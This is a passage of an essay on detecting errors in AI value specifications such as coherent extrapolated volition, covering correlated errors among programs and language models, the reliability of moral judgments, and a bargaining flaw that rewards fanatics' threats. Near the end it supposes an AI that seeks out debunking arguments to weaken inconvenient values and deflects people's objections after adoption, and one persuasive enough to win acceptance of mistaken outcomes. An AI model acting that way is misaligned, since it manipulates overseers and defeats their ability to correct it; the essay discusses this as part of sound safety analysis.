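A short piece of algebra gives the exact relation between disagreement and error. Call the runs' answers f₁, f₂ and so on, their mean m, and the right answer t. Then

average of (fᵢ − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (fᵢ − m)².

It follows from writing each run's error as (fᵢ − m) + (m − t), which squares to (fᵢ − m)² + 2(fᵢ − m)(m − t) + (m − t)². The middle term disappears when we average over the runs, because m − t is the same for every run and the differences fᵢ − m average to zero, m being the mean.

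The left side is the runs' average squared error, which an observer can't compute without knowing t. The average of (fᵢ − m)² measures how much the runs disagree, and the observer can compute it from their outputs alone. Since (m − t)² can't be negative, the average squared error is at least as large as the disagreement. So if a right answer exists and the runs disagree at all, at least one run is wrong. If they agree perfectly, the average squared error is (m − t)², which could be zero or very large.

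Suppose the right wait before treating grief is twelve months. The table compares four runs that disagree with four that agree.

| Runs' answers (months) | Mean | Disagreement | (m − t)² | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 10 | 4 | 14 | 64 | 78 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 121 | 121 |

An observer who sees only the answers would worry about the top row, although the runs in the bottom row are further from the truth. Some worry about the top row is justified, because a disagreement of 14 means that the runs' root-mean-square error is at least √14, or about 3.7 months, whatever the right answer is.

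The algebra also works for yes-or-no questions if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Suppose the question is whether widows would want default treatment, and three of four runs output yes while one outputs no. The disagreement is 0.1875 whichever answer is correct, even though one run in four is wrong if the answer is yes and three in four are wrong if it is no. An observer therefore can't tell from the outputs which side is wrong.

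Disagreement also doesn't prove that the run the system acted on is the faulty one. In the top row, the ten-month answer is closer to the truth than any of the other answers or their average, so an observer who overruled a system for adopting this outlier would make things worse. But at most one of four different answers can be exactly right, so an observer with no reason to favour any run should think the adopted one at most 25% likely to be exactly right.

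The value of agreement depends on whether the runs tend to make the same mistakes. If each of four runs had a 10% chance of answering a yes-or-no question wrongly, and their errors were independent, all four would be wrong together once in 10,000 cases, so unanimity would be strong evidence. If the runs always erred together, all four would be wrong in 10% of cases and the three extra runs would add nothing. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), which combined the marks that three language models gave to students' work, states the general point that the gain from any way of combining judges depends on how correlated their errors are. It traces this point through several earlier works, including a 1995 paper by Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby, which used the same algebra for groups of neural networks.

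### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, a software engineering method, several people or teams write a program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system accepts the majority's output. The method's promised reliability depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

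The researchers asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

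Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, about 126 such inputs would have been expected. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The programmers' backgrounds didn't explain the pattern, since a preliminary analysis found that all the common faults involved programs from both universities.

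Some of the shared mistakes came from misunderstanding the problem. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a real computer. More than one program tested whether three points lie on a line without allowing for an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was not to blame, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or ordinary testing may catch the idiosyncratic faults and miss the common ones.

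The experiment could measure shared errors only because it had the reference program. Two earlier studies of N-version programming treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it, so they could not have detected a mistake that both versions made. Knight and Leveson admit that all 27 programs and the reference program might contain the same fault, which their own test would also have missed. There is no reference program for what humanity would want. The runs of an extrapolation also have much more in common than the students' programs did, because they normally share the data about people and most of the code as well as the specification.

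The experiment used only one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. The researchers concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they don't work. Defenders of the method criticized the study, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

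In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares the two studies, agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs, of which 21 failed the acceptance test. If the programs had failed independently, 6 joint failures would have been expected among the Pascal programs, but there were 426. For Rust the figures were 6 and 424, and for Python 57 and 424. Groups of programs that voted were still more reliable on average than single programs, but the improvement was much smaller than it would have been with independent failures.

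### Language models that make the same mistakes

A system might run the extrapolation on several different AI models in the hope that their mistakes would differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

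Models from the same company agreed in error more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. On the first leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in its agreement with another model's errors, while having the same maker went with a rise of 2.2 points. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are more often the same ones. A designer who replaced the extrapolation's models with better ones would therefore see more agreement between runs, but only partly because their answers were better.

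Kim and colleagues also show that when one model grades another, the judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overestimates models weaker than itself, and it marks down stronger models when they are right and it is wrong. The same would happen if designers used one run of the extrapolation to score another.

Comparing the models with random choice probably overstates how similar they are, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and two unrelated guessers would both tend to pick it. For someone relying on agreement, though, it makes little difference why the models make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson had made the same point about their programs failing on the same input in operation.

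In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Such correlation limits the benefit of extra runs. If n answers all correlate with one another at ρ, they carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. In the study on Fermi estimates, guesses from different models correlated at 0.591, so thirty of them were worth 1.65 independent guesses, and adding more could never raise that above 1/0.591, or about 1.7.

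Majority voting among models can do worse than using the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to fifteen models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the outputs alone didn't show which model to believe. Confidence is not a reliable guide either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models all gave wrong answers to 6 of 46 questions, and when models shared a wrong answer, each tended to repeat it across samples.

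All these studies compared models' answers with known answers or human ratings, and none asked what people would want after years of reflection. The closest to a value judgment was a test in which Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They compared the models' ratings with their own on 450 pairs and again found strongly correlated errors, although they acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. Models may share more errors on questions about what people would want after reflection, since they learned about human values from much the same texts. They may also have real disagreements that no answer key could settle.

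### One person, many idealized selves

The algebra assumes there is a right answer t. In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether there is one, even for a single person. They were criticising theories on which what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you had full information, including vivid knowledge of the lives you might lead.

Sobel asked how anyone could acquire that knowledge. If you sample the possible lives one after another, your memories of the earlier ones affect your experience of the later ones. If you forget each life before the next, it is unclear how you would compare them. Rosati argued that what a person can appreciate depends on her character. Somebody able to appreciate every possible life from the inside might be so unlike you that her preferences would have no special authority over you.

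So the widow may have more than one idealized self. One learned early about the medical harm of grief and came to see mourning as an illness. Another spent her first years of reflection among people who had mourned, and sees it as part of a marriage. Both now have all the facts and have heard all of each other's arguments, but they weigh those arguments differently. It is hard to say which has made a mistake. If neither has, the gap between two months and eight in the earlier example comes from a question that the widow's present character leaves open, and the disagreement is a false alarm.

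One way to get a single answer is to listen to the idealized self who is most like the actual widow. But she was idealized because she may be mistaken, so resembling her is an odd qualification. The idealized selves could also vote, but with a split of 40%, 35% and 25%, the outcome can depend on the voting rule, and the selves may disagree about the rule too. Another option is to trust whichever process the widow would endorse after going through it, but a thorough brainwashing would pass this test because it would leave her grateful for it. Finally, the actual widow could choose which self to listen to. This respects her, but it turns the extrapolation into advice, and a system that treats her without asking skips the choice that was supposed to settle the disagreement.

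An open question can still have wrong answers. Perhaps none of the widow's idealized selves would want the system to treat someone who has refused. If any wait between two and ten months is acceptable, the answers 2, 4 and 10 in the table's top row are all fine and only 0 is an error. Disagreement then no longer proves that a run is wrong, though a run far from all the others is still worth checking. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper about AI systems that support human flourishing, goes further. It does not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint, and works with many actors pursuing different human goals.

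On the constitutive reading, by contrast, the right answer is whatever the procedure yields with the designers' chosen settings. A run with other settings therefore answers a different question, and its disagreement shows no error. But if rerunning the chosen procedure with new random numbers gives a different answer, there is no single right answer under this definition unless the designers also define one particular draw, or the average of many, as right.

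An observer can try to tell an error from an open question by tracing the disagreement to its source. If one run assumes that 70% of untreated mourners recover within a year and another assumes 30%, somebody can check, and at least one run is wrong. Where the runs agree on the facts, the designers could give each run the other's reasons and let it continue. If their conclusions then converge, that suggests one of them had missed something, although both might have drifted into the same mistake. If they still disagree after long exposure to the same facts and arguments, that is better evidence of an open question, though not conclusive, since one run might not respond to good arguments.

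### Stopping, or accepting more than one answer

Yudkowsky expected some divergence and had two responses to it. The first is a stopping rule for a system early in its development. When spread and muddle grow too high, the system "does not guess" but leaves the problem for a programmer or shuts down in a controlled way. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely". He expected this to cover some of his critics' objections. If human moral judgment depended on something no machine could model, the system would detect that it couldn't predict people's judgments and would stop before doing harm. The clause about leaving options open is a milder form of the rule, and in the grief case it would mean no default treatment.

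Engineers had built machines on this principle by the 1980s. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus flap control that ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, and a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. The rule works for trains because a stopped train is usually safe. If a system stops treating grief after adoption, the widows it has already treated stay as they are, and others may lose help they had come to expect. This is one reason the rule suits a new system better than one that has been running for decades.

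The rule also has a gap, because spread measures how unpredictable a wish is under a given procedure. Suppose the run with doctors first predicts a wish for a two-month wait with near certainty, and the run with mourners first predicts a wish for eight months with equal certainty. Neither run shows much spread or muddle, so the rule would not stop a system that performs only one of them. The gap remains if the designers simply fix the order of arguments, but it would close if the procedure treated that order as an unknown fact about the future, since Yudkowsky counts dependence on unknown variables as spread.

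The improvements made during extrapolation may also cause low spread between runs. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but who, if he were nicer, would predictably move to Australia. That prediction is firm, but it depends on what the designers count as making him nicer.

His other response is to tolerate several self-approving endpoints, so long as people end up somewhere good to live. He suggests that CEV could first look for an endpoint that stands out as best, drawing on the extrapolated opinions of wise philosophers. He accepts that the programmers' choices will matter enormously, and that a bird chirping outside their window might too. He jokes that he would roll dice for the random seeds and then auction the dice as the ones that decided the fate of the species.

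Tolerance is sensible if all the endpoints are good, but the fact that people at an endpoint approve of it doesn't show that it is good. People in a world where nobody mourns could approve of it as firmly as people in a world where everybody does, and so could contented converts like Bob. Under these responses, unpredictability within a procedure is a reason to stop, but differences between starting definitions are tolerable. A bad setting would then go undetected unless the survey of endpoints revealed it, and the philosophers in that survey would themselves be products of an extrapolation with the same setting.

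## Outcomes that conflict with confident moral judgments

Philosophers produced by a badly set extrapolation may approve of whatever future it leads to, but people alive today could judge what the specification recommends. If it recommended torturing everyone who held the wrong religious beliefs, most people would at once conclude that it was faulty, even if they didn't know why.

### An argument that works in both directions

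If a specification is right, whatever it endorses is acceptable. So if it endorses torturing heretics, and torturing heretics is unacceptable, the specification is wrong. This argument is valid, but someone who trusts the specification can agree that it endorses torturing heretics and conclude that such torture is acceptable. The specification and the judgment can't both be right, and which one people should reject depends on how sure they are of each.

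In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described how a person might settle such clashes. She begins with her considered judgments, the ones she holds with confidence, after thought and in good conditions. She sets aside what she believed while frightened or angry, or when she stood to gain, and looks for principles that would account for the rest. When a principle and a judgment clash, she may revise either, and she goes back and forth until they fit. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium. He treated a few judgments, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, as provisional fixed points that any acceptable principle should fit.

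An extrapolated specification can conflict with a confident moral judgment just as a principle can, but the extrapolation is supposed to have already adjusted principles and judgments to each other on everyone's behalf. Yudkowsky tells people who imagine an awful outcome and recoil from it that the extrapolation works on the very part of a person that says "Yuck". A critic who cites her revulsion would then be counting it twice, but only if the procedure worked, which is the point in dispute. If the system modelled people badly and lost their revulsion, the judgment they hold today is evidence of what it should have counted.

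Yudkowsky doesn't think that people must defer to a CEV's output. If he disagreed with it, he might have missed some reasons, his own extrapolated wishes might differ from humanity's, he might be "an ornery guy" who would find fault with anything, or the extrapolation might be wrong. He feels no obligation to change his opinions to match the output, and he says there are things he would refuse to help with even if people coherently wanted them.

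On the constitutive reading, a moral judgment has no authority over the output but can still help predict it. Torture horrifies nearly everyone today. If the formula mostly adds knowledge and removes hatred, a faithful run would probably not endorse torture, so a system that endorsed it would probably have bad data or a faulty program. Such a conflict is therefore evidence of an error on both readings.

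### The arithmetic of a conflict

Suppose an observer is 90% confident that the specification gives the right answer to some yes-or-no moral question. She is 99% confident in her own answer, and she thinks that mistakes in one have nothing to do with mistakes in the other. Before comparing the answers, she should assign these probabilities:

| | Her judgment is right | Her judgment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
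| Specification is right | 0.891 (they agree) | 0.009 (they conflict) |
| Specification is wrong | 0.099 (they conflict) | 0.001 (they agree) |

If the answers conflict, only the cases with probabilities 0.009 and 0.099 remain possible. The specification is right only in the first, so this one conflict lowers the probability that it is right from 90% to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%.

The result depends heavily on the 99%. People often feel certain of things that they get wrong, so the observer's judgment may be less reliable than it feels to her. With the specification still at 90% before the conflict, the answer changes as follows:

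| True reliability of the judgment | Chance that the specification is right after a conflict |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 32% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |

Suppose an observer's judgment on yes-or-no moral questions is right 90% of the time. If the specification is at least as reliable, she has no reason to prefer her own answer when the two conflict. If her judgment is right only half the time, she learns nothing about the specification from the conflict.

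The result also depends on what her 90% referred to. She might have meant that the specification has a 90% chance of containing no faults, and she might think that even a faulty one would answer nine moral questions in ten correctly. A conflict then leaves a 45% chance that the specification is faultless, because most faults would not affect that particular question. A conflict is stronger evidence of a fault when it concerns a question that almost any fault would affect.

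The other assumption to examine is that observers make mistakes independently, since people can share mistakes just as runs of an extrapolation can. If a specification has a 90% chance of being right and two observers, each 90% reliable, both reject the outcome, that chance falls to 10% when their mistakes are independent but only to 50% when they always go wrong together. Agreement among a million people who share an upbringing may therefore provide only as much evidence as agreement among a few independent observers.

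The specification may also share some of the observer's mistakes, since it draws on people like her. Suppose it is wrong in 80% of the cases where she is wrong. When the two conflict, the specification then has only about a 2% chance of being right, because she is rarely the only one who is mistaken. But agreement is less reassuring, since the chance that both are wrong when they agree rises from about 0.1% to about 0.9%.

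An observer who checks many outcomes should expect some to conflict with her judgments even if the specification is perfect, because she will sometimes be wrong. If she checks a hundred and is 99% reliable on each, independently, she has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). One conflict in a hundred is therefore roughly what a perfect specification would produce, but ten would be hard to explain by her mistakes alone.

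### How reliable moral judgments are

Asking people for the same moral judgment more than once is one way to test whether it is as firm as it feels. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeats hard to spot. Thirty people took part in the first study and 82 in the second.

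Three of the six repeated questions were easy. In one, the first patient would gain twenty years of life and could work thirty hours a week after the transplant, while the second would gain ten years, could not work and was much more overweight. Participants chose the first patient 99.7% of the time. The other three questions were controversial. In one, the first patient would gain ten years, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain twenty years, had no dependents and had waited three years. Participants split 53% to 47%.

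Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as how often a person gave their most common answer to the same question. In the second study, it was 99.0–99.6% on the easy questions and 85.8–87.9% on the controversial ones. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to a controversial question about 10–18% of the time. They were less consistent on questions they found difficult. The changes don't look like misclicks, because the second study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. An earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, which Boerstler and colleagues cite, found that 8–20% of participants reversed their view on whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

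These figures limit how reliable a person's moral judgments can be. If a question has one right answer, a person who gives the same answer 86% of the time is right at most 86% of the time. If we use 86% in the earlier calculation, the specification still has a 59% chance of being right when it conflicts with her judgment. So an observer who learns that the system would give the kidney to the other patient shouldn't conclude that the system is probably mistaken, even if she feels strongly about the case. On the easy questions the limit is above 99%, so a conflict could be nearly as strong evidence against the specification as it first seemed.

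The stability of people's judgments only puts an upper limit on their accuracy, because people can be consistently wrong. A committed slaveholder would have given the same answer in all ten sessions. Most people also answered the kidney questions in less than ten seconds, which falls short of what Rawls meant by a considered judgment. In the 2010s the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether training and careful thought make judgments more reliable. They gave professional philosophers puzzles such as the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one. The order of the cases influenced the philosophers' verdicts, and they were no less susceptible than other academics. Neither time to reflect nor expertise in the issues removed the effect.

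Philosophers design trolley cases to be hard, so the finding that ethicists' answers can depend on the order of the cases is no reason to doubt that torturing heretics is wrong. It does undermine the authority of experts on questions that divide people. If a panel of ethicists disagreed with a specification about a trolley case, the panel might have agreed had it seen the cases in a different order.

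### A bargaining rule that rewards cruelty

Cederborg used a confident moral judgment to find a flaw in a version of CEV. That version, described on Arbital, handles disagreement between people's extrapolated wishes with a parliament that Bostrom proposed in a 2009 blog post. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI should do. They must bargain as though chance will settle the vote, as in a random dictatorship, although the parliament does not actually decide that way.

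The rule gives small groups some bargaining power. Cederborg (2023) points out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that without the rule, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else, however narrow its lead.

Cederborg then imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe, and aren't just claiming as a bargaining tactic, that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment possible. He assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so the outcome doesn't depend on an extrapolation error. The fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless the others offer them something better, and the heretics' delegates have to bargain as if that vote might win. The heretics' delegates can change that vote only by joining the fanatics' delegates in voting for a lesser punishment, which they will do if they prefer a near-certain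 lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum one.

Yudkowsky's 2023 note uses a scale on which heaven is worth +1, nothing is worth 0 and hell is worth −100. If fanatics make up 1% of the population and there is no deal, the heretics can expect a value of −0.01. So the heretics would rather let the fanatics have all the resources, provided the fanatics then do no harm.

The same calculation shows that fanatics can succeed even when they are rare. If they are a share p of the population and hell is h times as bad as heaven is good, the heretics' prospect without a deal is (1 − p) − ph. It falls below zero when p is more than 1/(1 + h). For h = 100 that is just under 1%, and for h = 1,000,000 it is about one person in a million. Heretics will also accept a worse deal when the threat is worse. If hell is 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, a 1% minority brings the heretics' prospect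 down to 0.99 − 100 = −99.01, and they would accept any certain punishment milder than that. According to Cederborg, the only limit on the agreed punishment is that a clever AI must be able to think of something far worse. In his example, the "lesser" punishment is to create a quadrillion minds for each heretic to care about and torment them all.

The parliament endorses this outcome, and nearly everyone would be far more than 99% confident that it is wrong, so they should reject the parliament. Cederborg doesn't claim that the outcome is bad in any "objective" sense, and he accepts that a man who hated all humans would not mind it. He also recognizes that a terrible outcome is a poor argument against a design if every alternative leads to the same outcome, so he describes a modified parliament. It ignores a preference about a person, say Steve, unless the preference expresses concern for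 Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. On any ordinary understanding of those terms, this removes the fanatics' threat.

He then extends the argument from the parliament to every AI that does what a group wants. He argues that Steve has no meaningful say over which preferences about Steve such an AI adopts, and that Steve should therefore oppose them all. This is a much larger claim than the one about the parliament, which fails because of a specific bargaining rule. A group may wish Steve well even though he can't control what it wants. The missing safeguard is a reason to look closely at other designs, but it does not follow that each of them would lead to anything like the fanatics' deal.

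One commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* doubted that the problem would matter in practice, because true fanatics are rare and would have few votes, and because people who call for eternal torture are confused and would not endorse it on reflection. Rarity is a weak defence, given how low the threshold falls as the threat gets worse. The appeal to reflection is better, because if extrapolation removed every wish to hurt others, nobody would be left to exploit the rule. Cederborg replied that the parliament would still give the most extra influence to whoever in the group was most determined to hurt others, whatever group it represented. A second commenter thought the same flaw could arise among five people sharing out cake and spankings if one of them were a sadist. By the formula, the other four would be better off getting neither cake nor a spanking than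 having no deal if a spanking were more than four times as bad as cake is good.

Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's point before any system had acted on the rule, and nobody had needed to wait for regret or compare runs.

The Arbital page dates from 2016, so the flaw remained in a published version of CEV for about seven years. Cederborg's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the time as over a decade, which fits if one counts from Bostrom's post. It took that long for someone to notice that the specification endorsed torturing heretics, although it was already clear that such torture is wrong. After adoption, the torture would have made the endorsement obvious. If an error's results looked harmless, someone would still need to work out what the system was doing and why.

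### Horror at a better future

The same inference would have misled people in the past. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 faced with the year 2000. Some would have been horrified that federal law forced every state to accept one answer to whether black people were people, instead of letting each state's white voters decide. Abolitionists would have been glad to see slavery gone, but most would have recoiled at marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition had been a mistake if it led to this. Their judgment against these marriages would have been confident and stable from day to day.

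The ancient Greeks in Arbital's example, appalled by a future without glorious deaths in combat, are in the same position. A Greek who was 99% sure that such deaths are good, and who did the arithmetic correctly, would give the specification an 8% chance of being right. His conclusion would still be wrong, because he had overestimated the reliability of his judgment.

Yudkowsky suggests that changes such as the end of private property, or a decision to upload everyone's minds into computers "whether they like it or not", might shock people today. The first might well be progress and the second sounds more like an error that a detector should catch, but he doesn't say how to tell which is which. If, as he believes, a sound specification is certain to horrify some people, and a faulty one is too, then horror alone is not evidence of a fault.

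How often the specification horrifies people might still help reveal a fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound specification would shock observers with 2% of its outcomes and a faulty one with 10%. If a randomly chosen outcome shocks them, the probability of a fault rises from 10% to about 36%. But nobody knows those rates, and the Greeks would have had no way to estimate them. Anyone with the power to override the output also has a motive to call their own discomfort an error.

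Some conflicts would reflect neither a mistake in carrying out the procedure nor moral progress. Arbital considers a future in which 90% of people, properly extrapolated, would happily allow artificial people to be owned as slaves. On the constitutive reading there is no error, and the remaining 10% want something else. On the evidential reading the procedure worked as designed but reached the wrong answer, because it drew on the values of people who don't care about the victims. The page concludes that fairness doesn't oblige the system's builders to run it if they would regret having built it.

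### Explaining the outcome

One way to separate error from progress is to explain the outcome and see whether people still object. When the extrapolation covers a short distance, as with Fred and box B, the explanation takes a moment. Someone from 1800 might need to spend years among the families who horrified him, but after that he might no longer object. In a dispute between humans, Yudkowsky would let Fred end the matter by saying that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, but Yudkowsky does not hold an AI to the same rule.

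The test works only if the system's explanations persuade people to accept sound outcomes more often than mistaken ones. A system far more intelligent than its audience might be equally persuasive about both. Suppose it convinces people to accept 80% of the sound outcomes that shock them and 60% of the mistaken ones. People would still object to 20% of the sound outcomes and 40% of the mistaken ones, so a surviving objection would double the odds of an error. If the system were equally persuasive in both cases, a surviving objection would not be evidence of an error. Before relying on the test, designers could ask the system to argue for outcomes that everyone agrees are wrong and count how many people it convinces.

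The test can't be applied to long-distance wishes, because present-day people can't weigh reasons they don't understand. Their continued objections therefore show little. Yudkowsky said he could accept a verdict he didn't understand, but would want a reason for accepting it that he did understand.

### Asking where a judgment came from

Another approach is to look at how people came to hold the judgment. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments meant to discredit moral beliefs by tracing them to natural selection. In their example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

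Evidence that people would hold a moral judgment whether or not it was true undercuts the judgment without refuting it. A judgment that has lost all its support is no more reliable than a coin toss, so a conflict with it leaves confidence in the specification at 90%, where it started. The horror at interracial marriage in 1800 is a good candidate for undercutting. People absorbed it in a society that depended on slavery and had strong incentives to believe that black people were inferior, and they would have felt it whether or not anything was wrong with such marriages. Learning this removes the horror as evidence against a future that includes such marriages, but it doesn't show that everything else in that future is good.

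Dale and Saad distinguish local arguments, which target particular values, from global ones, which target all moral values at once. Philosophers have used local arguments against the wish for retribution and against the belief that humans matter more than other animals. A global argument cannot help distinguish error from progress, because if natural selection discredits every human value, it discredits both the judgment that torture is wrong and the wishes that the extrapolation started from.

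Even local arguments can go too far. Dale and Saad give the example of an AI that correctly gives up prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts, then discards the belief that friends and family matter because that has a tribal origin too. A clever advocate can find an unflattering origin for almost any judgment. A system with some freedom to choose which arguments it considers could seek out those that weaken values it finds inconvenient, and after adoption it could offer a debunking story for each objection people raise. To guard against this, observers should also ask where the extrapolated judgments come from. If a system explains that people mourn only because evolution made them do it, for example, observers should ask what made the extrapolated people stop.

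The issue remains on the constitutive reading. Dale and Saad consider a view on which moral facts are whatever a process of reflection would settle on with full information. If someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop that belief through this process after learning how it evolved, then evidence about its evolution is evidence against the belief, even though nothing outside people's attitudes makes it false.

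For AI systems, Dale and Saad recommend erring toward too little change in response to such arguments, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct response would not make a dangerous system safe. They compare civilization to a child with a long life ahead, who can outgrow small mistakes but must above all avoid adopting goals that would destroy that whole life. Human observers have the same reason to keep a doubtful judgment when the outcome it forbids can't be undone. However, this policy can also prolong serious wrongs. A cautious observer in 1800 would have kept slavery a little longer while he made sure, which would have gravely harmed the people enslaved in the meantime.

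It also matters who objects. The Greeks were upset that nobody died gloriously, and the Americans were horrified by marriages that both partners wanted, but Cederborg's heretics are themselves the victims and would do anything to escape. Judgments that condemn the torment of unwilling people have lasted better than judgments that condemn what willing people do with their own lives. This rule isn't reliable, since slaveholders were unwilling to lose what they regarded as property, and it doesn't cover victims who can't object, such as Yudkowsky's infants or the widows after treatment.

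Dale and Saad also propose testing an AI design against a confident moral judgment. The design is a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks that can act only when its members largely agree. Researchers would give it made-up evidence that the human belief that early death is bad is merely an evolutionary accident. They would then ask it to vote on killing one person in return for a slightly larger budget, without telling it that the person is hypothetical. If every member voted to kill, the design would have failed. Researchers could test an extrapolation procedure in the same way, by asking it questions whose answers hardly anyone disputes. But they can only include questions whose answers they already trust, and they may be wrong to trust them, as the Greeks in Arbital's example would have been about glorious deaths.

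## Anomalies in how the specification is interpreted

A system could accept that killing a person for a slightly larger budget is wrong and still do it, because it doesn't count the victim as a person. Questions with undisputed answers would not expose this if the system understood the words in them differently from the people asking. It could misunderstand the words of the specification in the same way.

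Yudkowsky's formula is a single sentence, and some of its plainest terms have no settled meaning in cases he could not foresee. Yudkowsky asks what to do about someone with Alzheimer's disease. She may now have no wishes about her care, although she had firm ones ten years ago. Restoring her memories might count as making sure she "knew more", or as replacing her with an earlier person. "Agree" is also unclear. Yudkowsky has coherence rise as more people "actively agree", which may or may not include someone who has never thought about a policy but would say yes if asked. The rules that a system derives from the specification need interpretation too. In the grief case, the system treats grief unless the bereaved person refuses, and it is unclear in some cases what counts as grief or as refusing.

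Hart gave two reasons why the people who write rules can't settle every case in advance, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies them to AI. Rule-writers don't know which facts will arise, and they haven't decided what they want in situations they never imagined. Hart's best-known example is a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it's doubtful whether it covers a bicycle or a child's toy car, because the people who wrote it never decided how much quiet they would give up for children's play. A judge who rules on the toy car has to weigh those interests for the first time.

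Four interpretive anomalies would suggest that a specification is wrong: competent readers reach opposite verdicts, a term no longer refers to anything definite, a reading satisfies the wording but defeats its purpose, or the system applies the same clause differently over time. Doubtful cases alone are not evidence of an error, because every text has them.

### Opposite verdicts from one text

A widow who hears about the treatment in the week of the funeral answers "not now". One reader counts this as a refusal and leaves her alone. Another takes it as a request to wait and treats her a month later. A second widow won't let anyone describe the treatment to her, so it is unclear whether she has refused the treatment or only the information. Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, Fred, whose volition he calls muddled. Fred won't consider that the diamond might be in box B or discuss what should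 happen if it is, but he would be indignant to find box A empty. Readers can also disagree about what counts as "grief", for instance when a man mourns a wife who is alive but no longer recognises him.

An observer can detect such splits by giving several interpreters the same text and case, having them work separately, and comparing their verdicts. Unlike rerunning the extrapolation with other settings, this changes only the interpreter. Relying on one interpreter would hide the split. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the problem in court, where an American judge, Kevin Newsom, consulted a language model about the ordinary meaning of a disputed term. A single answer looks like a fact about the language and leaves out the rival readings at the center of the dispute.

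### Stress tests of written rules

AI companies write specifications that describe how their chatbots should behave, and use them in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for flaws in such a specification by measuring how much language models disagree. They began with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Adding versions in which the user leans towards one of the values brought the total to more than 410,000 requests, and the researchers kept a varied set of about 300,000.

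Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values had the larger deviation. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement pointed to flaws in the text by checking the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote. The researchers reasoned that if five varied answers all fail, the text is probably flawed, because at least one of them should comply with a clear and consistent text.

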